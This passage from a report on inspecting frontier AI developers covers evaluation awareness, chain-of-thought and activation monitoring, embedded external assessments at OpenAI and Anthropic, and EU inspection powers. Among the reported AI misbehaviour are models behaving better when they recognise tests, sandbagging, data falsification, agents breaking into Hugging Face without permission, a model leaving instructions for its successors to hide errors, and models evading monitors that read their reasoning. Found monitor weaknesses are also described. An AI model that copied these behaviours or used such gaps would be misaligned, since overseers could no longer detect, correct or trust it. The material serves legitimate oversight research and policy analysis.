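
Even so, a model may recognise a test and carry on as usual, so inspectors also need to know how much recognition changes its behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when it was told at the start that the environment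 was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of tests, misbehaves at a rate *r*<sub>1</sub> when it recognises one, and misbehaves at a rate *r*<sub>2</sub> otherwise. The tester will measure

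*ar*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *a*)*r*<sub>2</sub>.

Suppose a model misbehaves 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time when it sees no sign of one. If it recognises half the tests, the tester measures a misbehaviour rate of 20.5%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, the tester measures 9.7% and may report that misbehaviour has halved, although the model still misbehaves 34% of the time when it sees no sign of a test.

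Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six models heed warnings, and all six heeded them less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models often guessed the purpose of the test wrongly. Those that correctly inferred that they should heed the warning heeded it 61.3% of the time, while those that took it for an instruction planted to mislead them heeded it only 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only roughly. An inspector therefore can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured one.

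Astra's results are hard to interpret for this reason. Prompted by the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task attacks systems it has no permission to touch. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. But in simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

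Astra often wrote that the exercises might be simulated, and in September the institute did not yet know how much this had affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only simulated targets, the exercises are much weaker evidence about attacks on real ones. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly declared part of their surroundings simulated before acting, and a model that makes this mistake about a real company could damage it.

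In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36% of 100. Apollo concluded that the low rates it found for Astra were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days. METR had raised a similar concern in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had been able to catch it, and said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults.

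Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic. When OpenAI replayed its past coding tasks, it asked another model to tell the replays from the originals. That model picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. But OpenAI warned in December that stronger models notice small inconsistencies in simulated tools, so tests that seem realistic now may look artificial to later models.

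Watching real use avoids this difficulty, but it has limits too. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, says that auditors must sample a model's behavior without the model detecting them. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, replies that random samples don't let anyone anticipate problems. OpenAI also uses AI agents with a lot of computing power to search for faults, and these agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. However, RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that such searches show that a fault exists but not how often it occurs in real use.

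### The chain of thought

The chain of thought seemed to offer a way around some of these problems. A model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so on a hard problem it helps the model to write down intermediate steps and use them later. The text therefore often contains some of the reasoning that leads to the answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this text for signs of bad intent. This is especially useful when actions alone are ambiguous. A model that fails a test on purpose may give the same wrong answers as one that can't do better, but its reasoning may reveal the difference.

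Researchers knew this might not last. In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" means of monitoring, according to Gizmodo. The main known danger is training that grades the reasoning itself, which can teach a model to leave its bad intentions out of the text. Some of Anthropic's training graded the reasoning by accident. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding such training.

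OpenAI measures how informative the reasoning is by giving a monitor questions with known answers. For example, researchers slip a hint into a problem, establish whether it changed the model's answer, and ask the monitor whether it did. The score is based on

(share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears).

A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones would score 0.72, while one that flags everything would score zero.

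In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially less informative than earlier models'. Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse too, but monitors that saw only actions did better. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which often omitted the evidence the monitor needed and was sometimes almost empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at length, but it remained in two tests. In one, an outside influence changed Astra's answers to health questions, while its reasoning justified them as if it had reached them independently.

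Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better than its predecessors. OpenAI tests this by giving models harmless instructions, such as to reason only in lowercase letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. A model that can't control how its reasoning looks probably can't disguise it either. gentic.news' *OpenAI's New Safety Metric Reveals AI Models Struggle* (2026) reports that as recently as March, OpenAI called its models' poor performance on such tests encouraging.

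OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly train Astra by grading its reasoning directly. If so, avoiding such training is not enough to keep the reasoning informative. OpenAI was still investigating the cause in September, but it noticed that control over reasoning rose along with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra can do tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes, though this range is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all the tasks in the set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass seven minutes only by 2028.

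OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent text, so anything that requires long deliberation should still leave a trace that a monitor can see. But a model that can do half an hour of human work without writing anything down can also do some harmful things without leaving a trace.

OpenAI also told Astra to carry out sabotage and conceal it, which is a harsher test than ordinary use. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. A highly sensitive monitor that also checked its actions caught nearly every attempt. An inspector should therefore ask for records of what a model did as well as what it wrote. But sensitive monitors raise more false alarms, and OpenAI's production system did not always rate the sabotage as urgent enough to alert its security team.

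OpenAI released Astra despite these findings, mainly because it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of behaviour. But a model that recognises those tests may behave better in them than in real use, and OpenAI mostly detects that recognition by reading the chain of thought. If the reasoning becomes less informative, the measured rate of evaluation awareness becomes less reliable. Transluce has seen signs of this. It found that models behave slightly differently depending on who they take the user to be, and are more cautious with AI company staff. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, but Steinhardt says this is no longer visible in newer ones.

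OpenAI says in the system card that it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are well behaved. By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which in some tests was even better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter most, though he accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

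Changes in how developers build models could make the models' reasoning harder to read. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so lets a model do more work between written words. OpenAI is quite confident that this design did not cause Astra's increased control over its reasoning. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried mainly that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Such a standard might help, because a company that sacrifices some performance to keep its models' reasoning readable could otherwise lose business to one that does not.

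### Reading the activations

If a model's text reveals less, inspectors can look at the activations that produce it. Activations are numbers that people can't interpret directly, so inspectors use interpretability tools to look for patterns in them that correspond to ideas, such as a city or the possibility that a user is lying.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a new tool of this kind, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that it identifies the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it goes on to write them. In simplified form, let *x* be the activations at one layer and *y* the scores of the words the model might produce later. The researchers measure how a small change in *x* changes *y*,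 average this over many contexts, and get a table of numbers

*J* = average of ∂*y* / ∂*x*.

Multiplying new activations by *J* gives a score for each word, and the highest-scoring words suggest what the model is ready to talk about. Averaging over many contexts picks out links that hold in general rather than in one sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that these concepts work somewhat like the part of human brain activity that a person can report and deliberately reason with. Most of the model's processing doesn't involve these concepts. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open-weight model, so outsiders can try the method. It adds that the result does not show whether Claude has any subjective experience, but an inspector doesn't need to know that.

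Interpretability tools already help assess commercial models. Anthropic got its 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 by reading the model's activations during its audit. Such readings can detect awareness that the model never puts into words, which matters more as chains of thought become less informative. OpenAI also lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

The argument for expecting usable inspection is that an inspector may only need to answer limited questions, such as whether a model recognised a test or believed its own statement. A detector with a known error rate can help answer them even if nobody understands the rest of the model, much as a doctor can use a blood test without a complete theory of the body. The experiments with planted lies support this view, since access to a single layer of activations provided most of the benefit.

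Skeptics of full understanding argue first that a frontier model has far too many weights for people to follow one by one, and that any summary short enough to read must leave a great deal out. The J-lens captures ideas that a model could put into words, but Gurnee and colleagues say most of the processing happens elsewhere. Skeptics can accept all the paper's results and still doubt that an inspector could use them to certify that a model has no hidden aims.

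These positions are compatible, because a tool can be useful without explaining everything. The harder disagreement is whether dangerous behaviour has to pass through the part of a model that tools can read. If models need that part for deliberate reasoning, a long, complicated plan to deceive should show up there. But a bad habit from training might operate automatically, as when a person drives home without thinking about the route. Researchers could plant both kinds of behaviour in models and compare how often the tools find them. Until they do, the poor results of lie detectors on unfamiliar kinds of lie are a reason for caution.

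Interpretability tools could also lose their value in the same way as the chain of thought. If a developer trained a model until an activation detector stopped raising alarms, the model might stop misbehaving, or it might represent the misbehaviour in a form that the detector misses. Inspectors would therefore want some detectors that the developer has never used in training, and would need white-box access to run them on an unreleased model. Without that access, the public has to rely on the company that built the model for figures such as Anthropic's 43%.

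## Inspections carried out inside AI companies

Outsiders have inspected real frontier models for several years, at first by testing them through an interface and more recently by working in the developers' offices. Nobody planted the faults in these models, so there is no list of known faults to check the findings against. The value of a result depends on how many people inspected the model, how long they had, what they could see and who decided what to publish.

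### Testing before release

The oldest kind of inspection happens shortly before a company releases a model. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. For GPT-5, outside teams examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments and hack. OpenAI calls this "open-ended testing" because the teams use their own methods, but each team works on a particular risk and OpenAI sets the scope.

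Governments take part through the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI wrote that it had worked with both institutes and with private evaluators. It gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for release. OpenAI said it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so the company decides what is relevant. The UK institute also publishes some results itself, such as those from simulated exercises in which GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets.

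Private evaluators have built up a longer public record. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments between August 2024 and July 2026: 12 for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Most of them looked for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had previously studied. It also found evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 underperformed on purpose. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the model anyway, as developers do not need approval from private evaluators such as Apollo.

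In a finding dated 9 July 2026, Apollo reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. Two days later, OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, some of them running on versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails. Apollo's finding may still have been correct, because the earlier models it compared with Sol might have done the same in that situation. The finding also did not cover the hacking test that OpenAI was running internally.

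### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outsider can also check a developer's own argument that its models are safe enough. Anthropic makes such arguments in its risk reports, and METR reviewed two of these reports in the spring of 2026. The first was about whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. METR read the full report, including the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, and judged the removals against four criteria (METR, 2026). This let readers learn what an outsider thought of the removals, even though they couldn't see the missing passages themselves.

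The second review covered the risk of AI automating AI research. Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of how its staff used its models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

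In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's argument also missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR later estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, which suggests that this criticism was justified.

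A review like this can expose a weak argument with little effort and no interaction with a live system. It is less likely to find a fault that the company's staff have missed, because the reviewers work mainly from what the staff wrote.

### METR's pilot at Anthropic and its report on four companies

In a March 2026 pilot, one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic red-teaming the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Red-teaming means attacking a safeguard to find its weaknesses. The pilot revealed the flaw, mentioned earlier, that depended on a single setting in Anthropic's infrastructure. But one person looking at one safeguard for three weeks learns little about the rest of the company, such as how it trains its models.

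METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, covered far more ground in less depth. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast progress was going. METR combined this with its own tests, public sources and the findings of a recent embedded red-teaming exercise, apparently the one at Anthropic.

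METR concluded that agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", which its *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. METR considers its own exercise the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind so far, and the access was certainly unusual. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically without waiting for a product launch. The assessment could therefore cover models that their developers might never release.

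METR depended on the companies for much of its information about internal use. It first wrote a private report for each company, and each then approved which non-public details METR could disclose. This arrangement probably encouraged the companies to share more than they would have with a journalist, but it also means readers of the public report can't check all the evidence behind the conclusion or tell which details a company held back.

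### The Hugging Face inquiry

The incident that most changed the companies' attitude took place between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents, which it had tried to isolate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

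OpenAI then let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI agents under control. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand, and they could not query the main model involved.

The three researchers had six days. Even if they had spent eight hours a day only reading the agents' messages and files, they would have had about seven seconds for each one. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and often left out key details. He also said the field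 lacks good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

METR reported on 26 August that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. This finding deserves more caution than the number of agents that took part, because researchers can count participants from the records but have to infer a motive from what the agents wrote. The usual way to test such an inference is to repeat the situation with one detail changed, for example by telling the model exactly how the scoring works and seeing whether it still attacks. The researchers could not run that experiment on the main model because they did not have permission to query it.

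The inquiry still gave the public an account of the incident that did not come only from OpenAI. It also showed that access to records is not enough if inspectors lack the time or reliable tools to read them.

### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood also carried out a separate review at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher. The two could examine internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. Restrictions like these address AI companies' stated fear that embedded evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival.

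The researchers found several new weaknesses. One would have let an agent keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. Another might have let agents running on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, bypass security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them. These findings affect how to interpret OpenAI's claim that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of its internal agents' activity. That figure is an average over agents that mostly aren't trying to hide, so it is little help in estimating what the monitoring would miss if an agent found a way to switch it off.

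OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but they had not verified the fixes. They had assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so their results were partly out of date when they published them on 22 October.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose that information on their own. In some earlier evaluations, they had been free to do so. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

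### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to control the speed of AI progress. The first step he proposed was to have outside evaluators work inside the companies, and he committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at his company. Apollo Research understood the companies' pledges to cover training, evaluation and deployment.

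Anthropic appointed METR, whose six researchers started in October under terms that list what they may not see. It also appointed Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Boise State Public Radio, the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

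### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments. Each organisation had a separate task.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, approved staff |
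| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures OpenAI may have missed; in a second assessment, the monitors | Samples of that run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests of models after post-training | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools | Model internals during training, to find and correct faults | What Goodfire calls "deep access" to internal models and systems |

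Some of these tasks are closer to inspection than others. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen run. OpenAI has agreed only preliminarily to the second assessment. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it does less to help outsiders judge the company.

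Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they will see relevant code and data, as well as reinforcement learning results, including the rewards and any available reasoning. They can also query intermediate checkpoints. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not because it is unflattering.

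OpenAI selects the employees with whom Apollo may discuss confidential matters, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. According to Infobae, the assessors must also keep a record of formal conversations and work on OpenAI's computers. These rules may discourage an employee who wants to report a problem without the company knowing who raised it.

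Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and the other on tests, internal use and whether monitors could detect subversion. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions, which the two evaluators who reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in the summer were not free to do.

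A separate rule covers what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or if Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if no record of the fact exists.

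### Apollo's four claims

Apollo organises its assessment around claims that it can try to refute. It assesses subversion, in which a model undermines the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. The concern has some basis in OpenAI's own findings. UA.News reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and rule-breaking from users.

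The first claim is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert. To test it, Apollo needs the grading code, the rewards and checkpoints from different stages of training. In earlier joint work, Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leaders say they prefer. Such a model isn't necessarily subversive, but it might become so if a flawed grader rewarded subversion.

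The second claim is that strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion. One clear case of subversion would refute it. If Apollo finds none, the result will be hard to interpret because the models may have recognised the tests. Apollo's low scores for GPT-6 Astra were hard to interpret for the same reason.

The third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, avoids this difficulty because it is about real work. But it covers every model and every task, and Apollo can check only a sample. It also depends heavily on the fourth claim, that monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion. If models attempt subversion once in 100,000 tasks, a reviewer who never misses an attempt needs about 300,000 random transcripts for a 95% chance of finding one, and a reviewer who recognises only one attempt in ten needs about 3 million. If some kind of subversion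 leaves no visible trace, reviewers will not find it however many transcripts they read. Apollo therefore needs a good estimate of how often its reviewers recognise an attempt before a sample with no detected attempts can support the third claim. It could get this estimate by planting examples.

This design makes gaps in access visible. When an assessor promises only to "review safety", nobody can easily tell which missing file matters. Apollo can instead report against written claims, saying for instance that it lacked what it needed to test the third one, and readers will know that claim remains unsettled.

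### The case against the agreements, and OpenAI's reply

Critics argue that OpenAI has not done what Altman promised. Ordinary employees can talk to colleagues without asking the company first, and can read the internal messages in which staff discuss their work. None of the four assessors can read those messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but concluded that they do not meet Altman's commitment. He also noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September. According to ITPro, OpenAI described its commitment under the accord as allowing independent assessments of its safety controls, which is much easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge.

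Transluce, one of the assessors, said its access was not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo, another assessor, had earlier said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, although it also called the pilot an ambitious first step. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that the company has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms.

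OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and had chosen the ones that matter most for assessing key safety claims. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and request formal statements about things they learn informally.

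The lack of an agreed standard is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but OpenAI had proposals to work from, one published by GovAI in September and another by METR in October. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was narrower than METR's proposal. The critics are right if "employee-like access" is given its plain meaning.

How much access is enough depends on the task. METR's samples from one training run may well be enough to find misbehaviour in that run. Apollo's task is harder because its third claim covers internal use of OpenAI's models in general. This was the background to the public dispute in early December between Apollo's Alex Meinke and OpenAI's Mark Chen. Chen described the access as initial and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence the company's decisions while talks were still open.

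The agreement's structure may explain part of the dispute. Apollo is to assess the claims in two stages, and OpenAI's announcement specified the access for the first. If Chen was describing only a starting point, OpenAI can still widen the access later. Without wider access, Apollo may be able to conclude something about the first claim for one model but very little about the third. By 5 December neither side had given a date for Apollo's final report.

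### What the cases show about feasibility

| Inspection | People and time | Access | Main result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release, since 2023 | Public and private evaluators, usually for days or weeks | Early checkpoints and versions close to release | Signs of deception, underperformance and evaluation awareness in some models | Little view of training or internal use; developers choose what to report in system cards |
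| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, March and May 2026 | METR staff working from documents | Unpublished evidence and written answers | Anthropic's conclusion on automated research lacked adequate support | Reviewers relied on what the company had recorded |
| METR's pilot at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents | A flaw that depended on one infrastructure setting | Covered one safeguard |
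| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR staff, four companies | Most capable internal models, chains of thought, information on internal use | Agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment | Companies supplied much of the information and approved disclosures |
| Hugging Face inquiry, July to August 2026 | Three people, six days on site | Records of the incident | About 700 of 1,200 agents took part | Seven questions; no queries to the main model; unreliable AI agents did much of the analysis |
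| Review of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | Two people, three weeks | Code, documents, some staff | A way to hide hundreds of actions from monitors | Nobody outside checked the repairs; OpenAI could remove material without readers knowing |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, continuing | Like an employee's, with listed exclusions | Models improving about twice as fast | Estimate too uncertain to settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold |
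| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, four months | Selected models, records and staff | No report by early December | Scope in dispute; OpenAI must confirm what staff say |

One person at Anthropic and two at OpenAI each took about three weeks to find weaknesses in systems that the companies relied on to monitor their own agents. The weaknesses were in software and procedures, so the inspectors could find them even though the problem of understanding a model's weights remains unsolved. This is good evidence that a government could get something useful from inspections now, particularly of monitoring and security.

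The same cases give little reason to think an inspector could declare a company safe. Two people found several serious weaknesses in three weeks, so a longer search would probably find more. More time has not removed every obstacle, either. Apollo's six people and four months amount to roughly 500 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face inquiry, but Apollo may still be unable to reach a conclusion if it can't examine the models its claims are about.

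Every company in the table also agreed to be inspected, and usually helped decide where the inspectors could look. A company willing to let METR in probably has less to hide than one that isn't. The success of these inspections is therefore weak evidence of what inspectors would find, or could even reach, at a developer that didn't want them there.

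## Legal powers to inspect AI developers, and their limits

A developer can turn inspectors away unless a law compels it to let them in. Such a law can give officials up to four inspection powers: to demand documents, to question staff, to enter the premises and observe the work, and to test the model. It can also give them a constraining power, which lets them order the developer to change or stop what it is doing.

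Officials with only some of these powers will miss things, because documents, interviews, visits and tests can each reveal faults that the others do not. An official who finds a danger but cannot give orders has to rely on publicity and persuasion.

Inspectors of banks and nuclear plants have most of the five powers, but officials who deal with AI have fewer. The table compares the main laws and agreements, an ordinary lawsuit, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July.

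| | Demand documents | Question staff | Enter and observe | Test the model | Order a change or a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | No express power | No express power | Yes, with access as deep as an employee's | Yes, including withdrawal from the EU market |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Through licensed private assessors | Through licensed private assessors | Through licensed private assessors | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent |
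| California SB 53 | Set reports only | No, but it protects whistleblowers | No | No | No, only fines |
| New York RAISE Act | Set reports and registration | No | No | No | No, only fines |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Yes | Providers must explain their data and algorithms | Inspections, with no detail on how | Assessment before public launch | Yes, including suspension |
| United Kingdom (no AI statute) | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | No |
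| White House Accord | No | No | No | No, but companies promise an external auditor | No |
| Lawsuit in a California court | Yes, if relevant to the case | Yes, under oath | Yes, if relevant | Yes, if relevant | Yes, by court order |

### How the EU's powers work

The European Union's AI Act gives officials the broadest powers of any Western law on frontier models. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, began enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

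The EU AI Office normally begins with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the scheme, since the Office can't judge a developer's compliance without reliable information about its models.

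If the answers are not enough, the Office may evaluate the model. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, also allows it to do so to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models), in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Office must first consult a board of member states, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

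The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies how deep this access goes, which Article 92 leaves open. The Commission may ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and alter the model's state while it runs. It may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the list is not exhaustive. It can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, because the developer could otherwise collect the test questions and train its next model on them.

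Under the regulation, access has to suit the aims of the evaluation, and the decision requesting it must specify the technical means and the time limit. When the Commission chooses experts, it has to consider any contract they have had with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research have both worked inside developers this year, so a developer could object to them, though the rule doesn't automatically exclude them.

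According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can also ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask for measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A request to withdraw or recall a model need only meet the general condition that the measure be necessary and appropriate. On paper, the Commission could therefore order a recall without inspecting the model, though it would need evidence to defend that decision in court. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, after a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

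A developer that refuses access or ignores a request for changes risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

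These powers are nearly open-ended over the model, because no list limits evaluators to particular tests. They are much weaker over the company. None of these provisions expressly lets officials enter an office or interview an engineer, although the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, lets the Commission do both. The outside reviewers who worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI found flaws in the companies' monitoring. An evaluation under Article 92 might expose such a flaw if access to the hosting infrastructure included the monitors, but Article 92 is about evaluating models.

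The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model has a similar gap. Using it takes the model away from European customers, but the developer could go on using the model in San Francisco. These measures would not have affected the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing them rather than selling them.

### How the Commission has used them

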